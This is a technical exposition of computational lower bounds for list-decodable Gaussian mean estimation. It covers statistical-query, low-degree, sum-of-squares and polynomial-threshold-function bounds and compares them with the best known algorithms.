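An ordinary estimation algorithm gives one answer, which can be right for at most one of the nearly perpendicular directions. The proof in the list-decoding paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues has to account for the many answers that a list-decoder gives.

The possible true means are μv for v in S. Any two of these means are more than μ apart, because the angle between their directions is well over 60 degrees. Each candidate is therefore within μ/10 of at most one of them, so a list of L candidates succeeds for at most L directions.

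Suppose now that nature picks v at random from S and the algorithm makes q queries of tolerance √(2γ). As long as the oracle returns Gaussian averages, the queries and the final list do not depend on v. For the algorithm to succeed, v must be one of the directions that some query rules out or one of those that the list serves. The probability of this is at most

(2qχ²/γ + L)/|S|,

where |S| is the number of directions in S. The bound also holds for a randomised algorithm, by averaging over its random choices. To succeed with probability 2/3, the algorithm must therefore have L ≥ |S|/3 or q ≥ |S|γ/(6χ²), and both quantities are exponentially large. It can avoid them only by making a query with a tolerance smaller than √(2γ).

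### The 2017 theorem

The remaining ingredient is the size of χ² for the moment-matching distribution A. The density of E is at most twice the Gaussian's, so E contributes only a bounded amount. The clean points contribute

α² ∫ N(μ, 1)²/G dx = α²·exp(μ²),

and χ² is therefore at most exp(O(μ²)). Substituting μ of order α^(−1/k) gives the theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

For every k and every ε between 0 and 1/2 there is a constant c_k > 0 such that the following holds for all sufficiently small α and all n > k^(3/ε). Suppose that an SQ algorithm returns a list which, with probability at least 2/3, contains a candidate within c_k·α^(−1/k) of the true mean. Then the algorithm does at least one of three things:

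- It makes a query with tolerance at most exp(O(α^(−2/k))) · n^(−(k+1)(1/4−ε/2)), up to a constant factor that depends on k.
- It makes at least exp(Ω(n^ε)) queries.
- It returns at least exp(Ω(n)) candidates.

In their 2024 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues restate the result in this form. The formal theorem in the 2017 preprint has a misprint, a missing minus sign in the exponent of n.

If we ignore the exponential factor for now and take ε close to zero, the critical tolerance is about n^(−(k+1)/4), and simulating one query at this tolerance takes about n^((k+1)/2) samples. In 1,000 dimensions, that is about 32,000 samples for k = 2, 32 million for k = 4 and 32 billion for k = 6, up to constants. The bound also holds for VSTAT(t) with t up to about n^((k+1)/2), so STAT's inefficiency with rare events does not explain these sample sizes.

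Each query takes at least one step of computation, so the second alternative means exponential running time. The third does too, because an algorithm needs time to write down its list. An SQ algorithm that runs in less than exponential time must therefore make at least one query accurate enough to require about n^((k+1)/2) samples.

The theorem does not set a minimum number of samples for slow algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues stress this about all their bounds of this type. The slow search over a grid of directions also fits the SQ model. With μ = 5, it can query how often u·x exceeds 4 for each direction u in the grid, and one set of samples, of size proportional to n, is enough to answer all of these queries.

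For fixed α, the theorem implies that the complexity of an efficient SQ algorithm is at least a power of n whose exponent grows roughly in proportion to k, as it does for the known moment methods.

### Where the 2017 bound becomes empty

The factor exp(O(α^(−2/k))) can be so large that the theorem rules out nothing. The values of f lie between −1 and 1, so an oracle with tolerance 1 can answer zero to every query, and the theorem has no force if its bound on the tolerance exceeds 1. This happens when α^(−2/k) exceeds a constant times log n, that is, when α falls below roughly (log n)^(−k/2). For example, with one clean point in a million, four matched moments and μ = 10.3, χ² is about 10³⁴, and the bound on the tolerance drops below 1 only when n exceeds about 40 trillion.

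Small clean fractions matter in applications. Diakonikolas and colleagues mention crowdsourcing, where the share of reliable data may shrink as the dimension grows.

The weakness comes partly from the correlation bound. In the example with α = 0.01 and μ = 5, χ² is about 7.2 million. For two directions with u·v = 0.1, the bound |u·v|³·χ² is 7,200, but the exact sum Σaᵢ²cosⁱθ is 0.0006. Most of χ² comes from terms of degree around μ² = 25, which the exact sum multiplies by about 0.1²⁵, making them negligible, while the bound multiplies them by 0.1³.

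The exact sum alone does not repair the proof, because χ² also determines how many directions a query can rule out. In 10,000 dimensions, the critical tolerance √(2γ) would improve from a meaningless 120 to 0.034, but the limit of 2χ²/γ directions per query would rise to 25 billion, so three queries could eliminate all 70 billion directions. The set of directions grows with n, so the exact sum does help for larger n, but only while exp(μ²) is small compared with the number of directions.

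### Fixing the query and varying the direction

In 2024, Diakonikolas, Kane, Ren and Sun removed the chi-squared distance from the bound. They analyzed how much the average of a single query f changes when v is a random direction, instead of comparing distributions in pairs.

They expand the query itself in Hermite polynomials in n variables. The coefficients of degree j form a tensor Tⱼ with nʲ entries, and because |f| ≤ 1, the squares of all the coefficients of all degrees add up to at most 1. Write Tⱼ(v) for the sum of the entries of Tⱼ, each multiplied by the corresponding product of j coordinates of v. Ignoring questions of convergence,

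E_v[f] = Σⱼ aⱼTⱼ(v),

where E_v is an average under P_v and the aⱼ are the Hermite coefficients of A, as before. The term for j = 0 is the Gaussian average of f. The terms for j = 1 to k vanish because A matches k moments. The oracle's strategy therefore works for v whenever the sum of the terms with j > k is at most τ in absolute value.

For a random v, Tⱼ(v) is usually small. The average of Tⱼ(v)² over all directions v is at most the sum of the squared entries of Tⱼ times the average of |u·v|ʲ for a fixed direction u. For fixed j, the average of |u·v|ʲ is of order n^(−j/2), so the typical size of Tⱼ(v) is at most of order n^(−j/4). Similar bounds on higher powers of Tⱼ(v) imply that it exceeds a slightly larger limit only for an exponentially small share of directions.

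The coefficients aⱼ can still be huge, since they make χ² large. To control them, the proof discards the part of A outside an interval [−B, B], with B slightly below n^(1/4). Let k be even. The k-th moment of A equals the Gaussian's, so by Markov's inequality only a fraction of order B^(−k) of A lies outside the interval. Removing this fraction changes the average of f by at most about n^(−k/4).

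Inside the interval, |x|ʲ ≤ B^(j−k)·|x|ᵏ for j ≥ k, so the j-th moment is at most B^(j−k) times a constant. The coefficient aⱼ obeys a similar bound, and each remaining term is at most about

B^(j−k) · n^(−j/4) = n^(−k/4) · (B/n^(1/4))^(j−k).

Because B is below n^(1/4), these terms shrink geometrically as j increases, and their sum is at most about n^(−k/4). Very high degrees and the small error that the cut introduces in the first k moments need separate estimates, but neither changes the result.

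The argument works even when α is extremely small. If μ = c_k·α^(−1/k) is larger than n^(1/4), cutting A at B removes nearly all the clean points. But then α is less than a constant times n^(−k/4), so there are too few clean points to affect a query at that tolerance.

The strengthened theorem has the same three alternatives, but for fixed even k the critical tolerance is now about n^(−k/4) and does not depend on α. The exact exponent is −((1−λ)/4 − ε)k, where λ and ε can be arbitrarily close to zero when k is fixed. The theorem also allows k to grow with n, up to n^λ/log n. Simulating a query of this tolerance takes about n^(k/2) samples. For constant α, this bound is weaker than the 2017 bound by a factor of √n, but it remains meaningful as α shrinks.

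To rule out list-decoders, the authors use all directions instead of a finite set. After fewer than exponentially many queries, almost every direction is still consistent with the oracle's answers, and the consistent directions are all equally likely. A candidate within μ/10 of μv must point within 6 degrees of v. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 10⁹⁹ is that close to any given candidate. A list must therefore be exponentially long to have a reasonable chance of success.

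### Why the exponent contains 1/4

A query that depends only on the projection onto a guessed direction u has Tⱼ(v) proportional to (u·v)ʲ, which is typically of order n^(−j/2). If all queries were like this, the critical tolerance would be about the square of the one in the theorem. The bound n^(−j/4) allows for queries that involve all directions equally, such as functions of the length of x. For j = 2, the tensor of such a query can be the identity matrix divided by √n, which gives Tⱼ(v) = 1/√n for every v, so no direction has to be guessed.

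In the example with α = 0.01 and μ = 5, the squared length of a data point has mean n under both hypotheses. Its variance is 2n under the standard Gaussian and about 2n + 6.4 under P_v, because the fourth moment of A is 9.4 instead of 3. In 10,000 dimensions, estimating the variance to within an error of about 6.4 takes about 20 million samples, compared with the nine trillion needed when using the third moment along a random direction.

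The same idea works for any even k. The squared length of x is ξ² plus the squared length of its perpendicular part, and the perpendicular part has the same distribution under both hypotheses. Subtract n from the squared length, divide by √(2n), and raise the result to the power (k+2)/2. In the average of this quantity, all contributions from moments of A up to order k match those of the Gaussian. The averages under the two hypotheses therefore differ by exactly

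(2n)^(−(k+2)/4)

times the difference between the (k+2)-th moments of A and the Gaussian. A statistical query must be bounded, so the algorithm also has to clip extreme values, which for a fixed A costs only logarithmic factors.

In an appendix to the 2024 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues use a polynomial of this kind to argue that a single query with tolerance of order n^(−(k+2)/4) can detect some hidden directions. Their theorem requires a tolerance of about n^(−k/4). The two exponents are nearly the same for large k, so no bound that assumes only matched moments can improve the constant 1/4 to a larger one. This optimality applies to detection. The query by itself does not help a list-decoder find the mean, because the length of a data point carries no information about which direction is non-Gaussian.

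## Lower bounds for low-degree polynomials and related methods

A statistical query algorithm has access only to averages of functions of a single data point. An algorithm with access to the dataset itself can also compare data points, so the case for hardness is stronger if it covers these algorithms too. The best-studied such class is polynomials in all the samples at once.

### Tests that combine samples

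A low-degree test computes a polynomial p in all nN coordinates of the dataset, with degree at most some bound d. It uses the value of p to decide between the null hypothesis N(0, I) and the alternative P_v. The usual measure of its success is the advantage

adv(p) = |E₁[p] − E₀[p]| / √Var₀[p],

where E₀ and Var₀ are the mean and variance under the null hypothesis, and E₁ is the mean under the alternative, averaged over v. Brennan, Bresler and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Algorithms and Low-Degree Tests Are Almost Equivalent*, call p a good distinguisher if its advantage is above 1. A large advantage does not guarantee a reliable test, because p may vary widely under the alternative. A lower bound can ignore this complication, since it shows that even the weaker requirement is out of reach.

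The pairwise comparison of samples is already useful in the example with α = 0.01, μ = 5 and two matched moments. Let

p = Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ)³, summed over all pairs i < j,

which has degree 6. Under the null hypothesis each term has mean 0 and variance about 15n³, and different terms are uncorrelated. Under P_v each term has mean 1.29² = 1.66, the square of the third moment of A. There are about N²/2 pairs, so the advantage is about

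(1.66·N²/2) / √(15n³·N²/2) = 0.30·N/n^(3/2).

In 10,000 dimensions it reaches 1 at 3.3 million samples. The earlier test based on the variance of the squared length, which uses one point at a time, needed about 20 million.

If the sum ran over all i and j, including i = j, it would be N² times the sum of the squared entries of the sample's third-moment tensor. Detecting the signal from a single typical entry would take about 600 billion samples. The polynomial needs far fewer because the sampling errors in different entries largely average out. An SQ algorithm that queried every entry would not be guaranteed this averaging, since its oracle's errors may be the worst possible.

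Unlike a low-degree test, which is a single polynomial fixed in advance, an SQ algorithm can adapt its queries to earlier answers, and its queries may take exponential time to compute.

### Why degree stands in for running time

A polynomial of degree d in nN variables has at most about (nN)^d/d! monomials of the highest degree, so a computer can evaluate it in (nN)^(O(d)) steps, and there is often a faster way. For example, with 3.3 million samples in 10,000 dimensions, a general polynomial of degree 6 has about 10⁶⁰ monomials, but the sum over pairs of samples takes only about five trillion inner products.

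Polynomials of constant degree can therefore be computed in polynomial time. Researchers usually also allow degrees of order log n, because some fast algorithms correspond to polynomials of that degree. For example, a spectral algorithm checks whether a matrix built from the data has an unusually large eigenvalue. The trace of the matrix's kth power is a polynomial in the data, and it reveals such an eigenvalue once k is of order log n. Brennan and colleagues also list the method of moments, message passing and counts of small subgraphs among the algorithms that reduce to low-degree polynomials. It is a conjecture that low-degree tests predict the limits of all fast algorithms, and it has exceptions.

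### The largest possible advantage

Let L be the joint density of the N samples under the alternative, averaged over v, divided by their density under the null hypothesis. Then E₁[p] = E₀[pL], so the numerator of the advantage is |E₀[p(L − 1)]|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best choice of p is the projection of L − 1 onto the polynomials of degree at most d. Its advantage is the root mean square of that projection.

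L is an average over v of a product with one factor P_v(xᵢ)/G_n(xᵢ) for each sample. Write each factor as 1 plus a remainder of mean zero, and multiply out. This gives one term for each set of samples, and the terms for different sets are orthogonal. A monomial of degree d involves at most d samples, so sets with more than d members contribute nothing to the projection. With C(N, t) for the number of sets of size t, and u and v for two independent random directions, the result is

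adv² ≤ Σ C(N, t)·E[corr(u, v)ᵗ], with the sum over t from 1 to d.

Here corr(u, v) is the same correlation between P_u and P_v as in the SQ proof.

The t = 1 term covers averages of functions of a single sample. If k is even, the lowest power of u·v in corr(u, v) is (u·v)^(k+1), which averages to zero because k + 1 is odd. The t = 1 term is therefore only of order N/n^((k+2)/2), ignoring factors that depend on A. It becomes substantial when N is of order n^((k+2)/2), which is also when the single query based on squared length begins to work. Pairs of samples contribute about N²/n^(k+1), which becomes substantial at a smaller sample size, when N is of order n^((k+1)/2).

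Larger sets do not lower this threshold by much. Recall that |corr(u, v)| ≤ |u·v|^(k+1)·χ². For random directions and any s ≥ 2, the average of |u·v|^s is at most (s/n)^(s/2). The term for sets of size t is therefore at most

[e·N·χ²·t^((k−1)/2)·((k + 1)/n)^((k+1)/2)]ᵗ.

If

N ≤ n^((k+1)/2) / (2e·χ²·(k + 1)^((k+1)/2)·d^((k−1)/2)),

every bracket is at most 1/2 and the whole sum is below 1. No polynomial of degree d then has an advantage above 1.

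For α = 0.01, μ = 3 and a Gaussian E that matches two moments, χ² is 0.81. In a million dimensions, no polynomial of degree up to 10 is a good distinguisher with fewer than 13 million samples, although on the order of a million samples are enough in principle.

The degree can even grow as a small power of n at little cost to the exponent. In their 2025 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues state such a bound for v drawn from a large set of nearly perpendicular directions. For any c between 0 and 1/2, and n at least a large enough power of k, all polynomials of degree below n^(c/4) have advantage at most 1 if N is at most of order

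n^((k+1)(1/2−c)) / χ².

They did not obtain it from the calculation above. They translated the SQ bound, using a theorem of Brennan and colleagues.

### The near-equivalence with statistical queries

For a hidden direction at fixed α, the SQ and low-degree lower bounds are both about n^((k+1)/2) samples. Brennan and colleagues explain that they agree because both depend on the distribution of corr(u, v) for random u and v. The advantage depends on the moments of corr(u, v), as the formula above shows, and the SQ bound depends on its tails, meaning how often it is large. Bounds on the moments of a random quantity give bounds on its tails, and vice versa.

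Their measure of the tails is a version of the statistical dimension, SD(N), defined as the largest q such that the average of |corr(u, v)| conditional on every event of probability at least 1/q² is at most 1/N. An SQ algorithm that solves the test with probability 1 − δ needs at least (1 − δ)·SD(N) queries to VSTAT(N/3).

The theorem connects this quantity with polynomials in both directions. Let d be even.

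- **From queries to polynomials.** Suppose that an SQ algorithm solves the test with far fewer than 2^(d/2) queries to VSTAT(N/3), and that the problem satisfies a condition called niceness. Then some polynomial of degree at most d² in 4Nd samples is a good distinguisher.
- **From polynomials to statistical dimension.** Suppose that some polynomial of degree d in N samples is a good distinguisher. Then SD(N′) ≤ (2N/N′)^(O(d)) for some N′ ≤ N.

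Degree corresponds roughly to the logarithm of the number of queries. The sample sizes agree much more closely than they would if one simulated each class with the other. For example, turning every monomial into a query would change N by a polynomial factor, which could erase the difference between n and n^(3/2) samples.

The polynomial-to-query direction does not produce an SQ algorithm, because statistical dimension only gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed. In some random constraint satisfaction problems, SQ algorithms with polynomially many queries need polynomially more samples than the bound from statistical dimension, so low-degree tests can be stronger than SQ algorithms.

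To go from queries to polynomials, Brennan and colleagues assume that no low-degree polynomial in N samples works. Every term in the sum for adv² is a squared norm, so none is negative, and a bound on the sum also bounds the term t = d. Since C(N, d) is very large, the average of corr(u, v)^d is then at most about (d/N)^d. A mild assumption about N samples therefore gives a much stronger bound for d samples, but this bound covers only the part of the correlation that comes from polynomials of degree up to d in each sample.

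A condition called niceness bounds the rest. A function of d samples is purely high-degree if it is orthogonal to every function that has degree at most d in at least one sample. The problem is nice if no purely high-degree function has an advantage above N^(−d/2)/4.

Planted clique, the problem of detecting a fully connected group of vertices hidden in a random graph, shows what can go wrong without this condition. If each pair of vertices is connected with probability 1/2, a graph on 1,000 vertices contains a fully connected group of 25 by chance with probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. A single query to VSTAT(4) asking whether such a group exists therefore solves the detection problem, because the oracle's answer is at most about 1/4 for an ordinary graph and at least 3/4 for a planted one. This is one step in the SQ model, although a direct search would have to check about 5 × 10⁴⁹ sets of vertices.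 For groups of size below n^(1/2−ε) in a graph on n vertices, no polynomial of degree much below log²n can distinguish the two cases.

The whole graph is a single sample here, and the query is a high-degree function of it. Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the graph into many samples. Another remedy is to add noise by replacing each coordinate of the planted data, with probability ρ, by a fresh draw from the null distribution. This reduces the advantage of a purely high-degree function by a factor of at least (1 − ρ)^(−d²). A small constant ρ is usually enough once d is of order log N.

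The low-degree bound for list-decoding does not depend on niceness. It only uses the result that low-degree polynomials fail when the statistical dimension is high, which Brennan and colleagues prove without assuming niceness.

### From a list-decoder to a test

These results concern testing, while a list-decoder estimates a mean, so applying them to list-decoding requires a reduction. The reduction described earlier tests each candidate's direction on fresh data. *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* adapts a different reduction from earlier work on regression. That reduction runs the list-decoder twice and compares the two lists.

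For ordinary mean estimation, the procedure splits the data into two batches and runs the list-decoder on the first. It then applies a random rotation to the second batch, runs the list-decoder again, and rotates the candidates back. If the data come from P_v and the list-decoder has error at most μ/4, each list contains a candidate within μ/4 of μv. Such a candidate points within 14.5 degrees of v, so some pair of candidates, one from each list, is at most 29 degrees apart.

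If the data are pure Gaussian noise, a rotation does not change their distribution, so the second list carries no information about which rotation the tester used. After the tester rotates it back, its candidates point in random directions relative to the first list. The cosine of the angle between a candidate from one list and a candidate from the other has mean 0 and variance 1/n. If each list has ℓ candidates, there are ℓ² such pairs, and Chebyshev's inequality shows that the probability of any pair being within 29 degrees of each other is at most ℓ²/n. With ten candidates per list in 10,000 dimensions, this bound is 1 per cent. For a uniformly random rotation, the true probability is exponentially small in n, so the test would also work with much longer lists.

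A lower bound for low-degree polynomials transfers to list-decoders only if the reduction fits the low-degree model. The sparse estimation paper reports that the reduction fits both the low-degree and SQ models.

Now take A to be the moment-matching distribution for list-decoding, with μ = c_k·α^(−1/k). Its chi-squared distance is at most exp(O(α^(−2/k))). Every polynomial of degree up to n^(c/4) therefore fails to detect the hidden mean when the number of samples is below about

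n^((k+1)(1/2−c)) · exp(−O(α^(−2/k))).

For fixed α and k, this is a power of n whose exponent grows in proportion to k + 1. As in the 2017 SQ theorem, the exponential factor can make the bound trivial when α is very small.

For even k, no proof can raise the exponent above (k + 1)/2 if the (k + 1)-th moment of A differs from the Gaussian's, because replacing the cube in the sum over pairs with the power k + 1 gives a polynomial with advantage of order N/n^((k+1)/2).

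### Sum-of-squares programs

Several algorithms for robust estimation and list-decoding solve convex optimisation problems, and the SQ and low-degree models do not cover such algorithms in general. *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) extended the lower bound to a large family of them.

Suppose an algorithm searches for a direction v such that the projections v·xᵢ resemble samples from A. A direct search is difficult because the possible directions do not form a convex set. A sum-of-squares program of degree D instead searches for a pseudo-expectation Ẽ, a linear map that assigns a number Ẽ[q] to every polynomial q(v) of degree at most D, as though it were the average of q over a collection of solutions. The map must satisfy Ẽ[1] = 1, never assign a negative number to a square, and satisfy the constraints of the problem.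 In the version that Diakonikolas and colleagues study, the constraints require that vᵢ² = 1/n for each coordinate of v and that, for each j ≤ D, the average of Ẽ[Heⱼ(v·xᵢ)] over the samples is close to the average of Heⱼ under A.

Any real collection of solutions gives such an assignment, but some assignments correspond to no solutions. Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, can search for such an assignment in about n^(O(D)) steps when N is polynomial in n. If none exists, this proves that the data contain no hidden direction of the required kind.

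The lower bound concerns data that really are Gaussian noise. Suppose that A matches k moments and satisfies some mild further conditions, and let ε be a small positive number. With fewer than

n^((1−ε)(k+1)/2)

samples, a pseudo-expectation exists with high probability for every degree D far below √(ε·log n/log log n). The program therefore cannot rule out a hidden direction, although there is none. The moment-matching distribution for list-decoding meets the conditions for fixed α and k. The paper's main theorem has the exponent k/2 because its k is the first moment that differs, which is k + 1 here. The exponent is sharp, since a spectral algorithm that uses the moment tensor of order k + 1 solves the test with order n^((k+1)/2) samples.

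Diakonikolas and colleagues construct Ẽ by pseudo-calibration. For each q, they choose Ẽ[q] to be a low-degree polynomial in the data. Its average against any other low-degree polynomial, taken over Gaussian data, equals the average that q(v) would have against the same polynomial if the data came from P_v. Most of the proof shows that Ẽ is never negative on squares, which means that a very large random matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The main part of this matrix was constant in earlier proofs of this kind, but here it contains a family of terms that depend on the data and are about equally large. The argument reduces to identities for products of Hermite polynomials.

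Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a sum-of-squares bound proved by pseudo-calibration also implies a low-degree bound. However, the direct low-degree bound covers degrees up to a power of n, while the new sum-of-squares theorem reaches only degree √(log n/log log n), which is about 2.3 in a million dimensions. The theorem implies a running time just above polynomial for sum-of-squares programs.

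The program in the theorem also differs from those that algorithm designers use. Several robust estimation algorithms include an extra variable for each sample to indicate whether it is corrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect these variables to add little power, but point out that their theorem does not cover them.

### Polynomial threshold functions

A polynomial threshold function (PTF) outputs 1 if p(x₁, …, x_N) ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, for some low-degree polynomial p. A polynomial with a large advantage under both variances gives a good PTF test, with the threshold halfway between its two means. A polynomial with a small advantage can still be useful for testing, because rare extreme values may dominate its variance while its typical values are well separated.

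The 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives a one-dimensional example. With one choice of parameters, a sample under the null hypothesis is 0 with probability 0.99 and standard Gaussian otherwise. Under the alternative, it is 0.001 with probability 0.99 and standard Gaussian otherwise. The rule "x > 0.0005" is correct more than 99 per cent of the time under either hypothesis. But the means of x differ by 0.00099 and its standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantage of the polynomial x is about 0.01. Polynomials of higher degree and more samples do not help if the shift is small enough. A bound on the advantage would therefore wrongly suggest that this testing problem is hard.

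For non-Gaussian component analysis, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a bound on PTFs directly. Let k be even and c between 0 and 1/4. Suppose that A matches k moments, that

N < n^((1/4−c)k),

and that k and the degree of p are both below a small power of n. Then the probability that the test outputs 1 differs by at most 0.11 between the two hypotheses. A reliable test needs a difference close to 1. The authors knew of no earlier non-trivial lower bound for general PTF tests, and Wein's survey had described ruling them out as apparently beyond current techniques.

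The proof replaces the N Gaussian samples with samples from P_v, one at a time. A Gaussian sample and a sample from P_v differ only in their coordinate along v, so the proof expands the test as a power series in that coordinate. The first k moments match, so the lower-order terms contribute almost nothing to the difference. For a random v, the test's derivative of order t along v is typically at most about n^(−t/4), up to factors that depend on t and the degree. Each replacement therefore changes the result by about n^(−k/4), and the total change after N replacements is small if N is well below n^(k/4).

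A threshold function jumps from 0 to 1 and has no such expansion, so the proof replaces it with a smooth approximation. The smoothing matters only where p is small compared with its derivatives. For a polynomial of degree d in Gaussian data, the probability that |p| is less than δ times the size of its gradient is at most of order d²δ. This bound grows slowly enough with d that the theorem covers degrees that are a power of n. The smoothing leaves a small constant error, so the final bound is a constant like 0.11 and does not shrink with n.

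The exponent k/4 is about half the exponent in the low-degree bound, but no larger exponent holds for all distributions that match k moments. Diakonikolas and colleagues construct an A that takes a value slightly above n^(1/4) with probability about n^(−k/4). A sample with this value has a noticeably larger squared length, because the squared length of a Gaussian sample varies by only about √(2n). With n^(k/4) samples, up to logarithmic factors, at least one such sample is likely to appear, and a PTF of degree about log n can detect it.

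This is another rare event for which the usual conversion from tolerance to samples overestimates how many samples are needed. A statistical query for long data points needs a tolerance of about n^(−k/4), which converts to n^(k/2) samples, but n^(k/4) are enough.

The list-decoding instance at fixed α has no such outliers. Its clean points lie at a fixed distance μ from the origin along v, and as the dimension grows, their extra squared length μ² becomes negligible compared with the variation of order √n. It may therefore be possible to prove a larger exponent for this instance. Diakonikolas and colleagues leave open whether a bounded chi-squared distance would allow this.

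For list-decoding, the theorem implies that a PTF needs either about n^(k/4) samples or a degree that is a power of n to detect a clean mean at distance of order α^(−1/k). The theorem covers more tests than a bound on the advantage does, but it proves a smaller sample requirement, so neither result implies the other. The PTF bound also doesn't involve a chi-squared distance, and it remains useful when α shrinks as n grows.

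The table compares the bounds for k matched moments, ignoring constants and arbitrarily small losses in the exponents. The 2024 SQ bound and the PTF bound are for even k.

| Model | Resource bounded | Samples needed | Effect of a shrinking α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical queries, 2017 bound | Number of queries below exp(n^ε) | n^((k+1)/2) | Bound weakens by exp(O(α^(−2/k))) |
| Statistical queries, 2024 bound | Number of queries below exponential in a power of n | n^(k/2), by the usual conversion | None |
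| Low-degree polynomials, by advantage | Degree below n^(c/4) | n^((k+1)/2) | Bound weakens by exp(O(α^(−2/k))) |
| Sum-of-squares programs | Degree far below √(log n/log log n) | n^((k+1)/2) | Theorem is for fixed α |
| Polynomial threshold functions | Degree below a small power of n | n^(k/4) | None |

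## What optimal error costs in samples and time

Each bound in the table pairs an error of order α^(−1/k) with a sample size of about n to a power proportional to k. The samples and time needed for optimal error therefore depend on how many moments the adversary can match while keeping the true mean farther from the origin than the optimal error.

### How many moments fit

A Gaussian sample lands more than u beyond its mean in a given direction with probability at most exp(−u²/2), a bound that equals α at u = √(2L), where L = log(1/α). This distance is 3.0 at α = 0.01 and 5.3 at α = 10⁻⁶. It is a convenient reference value for the optimal error, which the theory determines only up to a constant factor.

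If we ignore the constant c_k in the moment-matching lemma, the hidden mean sits exactly at the yardstick when α^(−1/k) = √(2L). Taking logarithms gives L/k = ½·log(2L), or

k = 2L/log(2L).

The best k is about 2L/log(2L), where L = log(1/α), because for larger k the hidden mean is so close to the origin that guessing the origin is good enough. This value is 4.1 at α = 0.01, 8.3 at α = 10⁻⁶ and 13.8 at α = 10⁻¹², and it grows on the order of log(1/α)/log log(1/α). With this k, a lower bound of n^(k/2) samples becomes n^(L/log(2L)).

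The constant c_k could invalidate this calculation, because k now grows as α shrinks. The 2017 bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues supports only μ of about α^(−1/k)/(2k). Setting this equal to √(2L) gives k ≈ (2/3)·L/log L for very small α, a third of the earlier value. When α is one in a million, the largest whole k drops from 8 to 3.

A more direct estimate removes the factor 2k. Outside [−1, 1], the Legendre polynomial Pᵢ is at most (2|x|)ⁱ in size. The i-th root of the average of |Z + μ|ⁱ is at most μ + √i. Together these show that the adversary's correction p is at most of order

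α · k² · (2(μ + √k))ᵏ

on [−1, 1]. The k-th root of k² is never much above 2, so the recipe works whenever μ + √k is below a fixed multiple of α^(−1/k). This allows k to reach (2 − δ)·L/log L for any δ > 0, once α is small enough. The order of k is therefore safe.

The constant factor in μ matters at any given α. For fixed k and very small α, the polynomial recipe gives μ ≈ c·α^(−1/k), where c is 0.25 for k = 2, 0.33 for k = 4 and 0.37 for k = 6, and approaches 0.5 as k grows. At α = one in a million, the recipe's mean is 10.3 from the origin for k = 4 but only 3.0 for k = 6, which is within the optimal error. With constants included, the recipe therefore supports a lower bound of about n² at this α, instead of n⁴. A better choice of E might give a stronger bound, since the limit on μ from even moments is 15.5 for k = 6 and 9.7 for k = 8. Going from testing to list-decoding loses a further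 factor, because the list must contain a candidate within μ/2 of the true mean, or within μ/10 in the statistical query (SQ) theorem.

### What the best algorithms pay

For a fixed α, on the order of n samples are enough in principle, but the known efficient algorithms need far more. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) also notes this gap.

The 2017 multifilter algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues looks for polynomials that vary too much over the dataset. When it finds one, it splits the data into overlapping subsets, at least one of which is cleaner than the original. With polynomials of degree proportional to L, it runs in time (n/α)^(O(L)) and reaches an error of about L^(3/2), up to smaller factors. When α is one in a million, L^(3/2) is 51, compared with 1,000 for methods that use only the covariance matrix. When α is 0.01, the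 figures are 9.9 and 10, so the extra computation gives no visible improvement at this level of precision. Diakonikolas and colleagues believed that an adapted version would reach the optimum but did not prove it.

For polynomials of degree above 1, the variance over the clean data depends on the unknown mean μ. The 2022 algorithm in *List-Decodable Sparse Mean Estimation via Difference-of-Pairs Filtering* avoids this obstacle by working with the differences between pairs of data points. The difference between two clean points has mean zero whatever μ is, and a fraction α² of all differences come from two clean points.

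The algorithm first looks for a sum-of-squares proof that the k-th moments of the differences are small in every direction. If none exists, the solver returns a pseudo-expectation that assigns each difference a score. The algorithm discards differences with probability proportional to their scores and tries again. On average, at most a fraction α²/6 of the discarded differences are clean. With probability at least 2/3, at least half of the clean differences survive.

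The algorithm then builds a graph on the original data points, using the surviving differences as edges. It picks a data point at random, keeps the neighbours that share many neighbours with one another, and averages them. If the starting point is clean, this average has a constant chance of being a good estimate, so about 1/α repetitions produce a good list.

For Gaussian data, the error is of order √k·α^(−C/k), where C is a constant. If k is proportional to L, α^(−C/k) is constant and the error is of order √L, which is optimal. The algorithm then needs n^(O(L)) samples and a similar amount of time. An earlier sum-of-squares algorithm took time (Nn)^(O(k)), which becomes n^(O(L²)) because N is n^(O(k)). Another earlier algorithm had an exponent of order 1/α⁴, or roughly 100 million when α = 0.01.

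The lower bound thus has an exponent of order L/log L, while the best algorithm has one of order L. These differ by a factor of log L, which is only 1.5 at α = 0.01, 2.6 at α = 10⁻⁶ and 3.3 at α = 10⁻¹². An instance that matched order L moments, with its mean still √L from the origin, would close this gap. The limit from even moments does not rule out such an instance.

The constants hidden in the O( ) are much larger than log L. The proof for the 2022 algorithm bounds the error by roughly 20·√k·α^(−6/k). Since k must be a power of two, the best choice at α = 0.01 is k = 64, which gives a bound of about 246. A randomly chosen data point has an error of only about √n, which is smaller than this bound in fewer than 60,000 dimensions. The proof also requires more than n^(5k) samples, which is n^320 when k = 64. These figures come from a chain of loose inequalities, so the algorithm may perform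 far better.

### Fixed and shrinking clean fractions

For a fixed α, n^(O(L)) is a polynomial running time, so the lower bound rules out small exponents but not polynomial time.

The clean fraction α can also shrink as n grows. For α = 1/n, L equals log n, so the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)). The lower bound is n to a power of order log n/log log n, which also exceeds every fixed power of n, so no SQ algorithm can achieve the optimal error in polynomial time at this clean fraction. For α = 1/log n, the algorithm's exponent is of order log log n, and log log n is only about 2.6 in a million dimensions.

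The 2017 SQ bound is strong enough for this conclusion, despite its factor exp(O(α^(−2/k))). At the k that corresponds to the optimal error, α^(−2/k) is 2L, so the factor is a fixed power of 1/α. When α = 1/n, this is a fixed power of n, and the rest of the bound grows faster. The 2024 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues matters for errors far above the optimum, where k stays fixed while α shrinks.

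### Prices in a thousand dimensions

The table gives the errors α^(−1/k) and, in the last row, the sample size n^(k/2) for n = 1,000. It ignores all constants.

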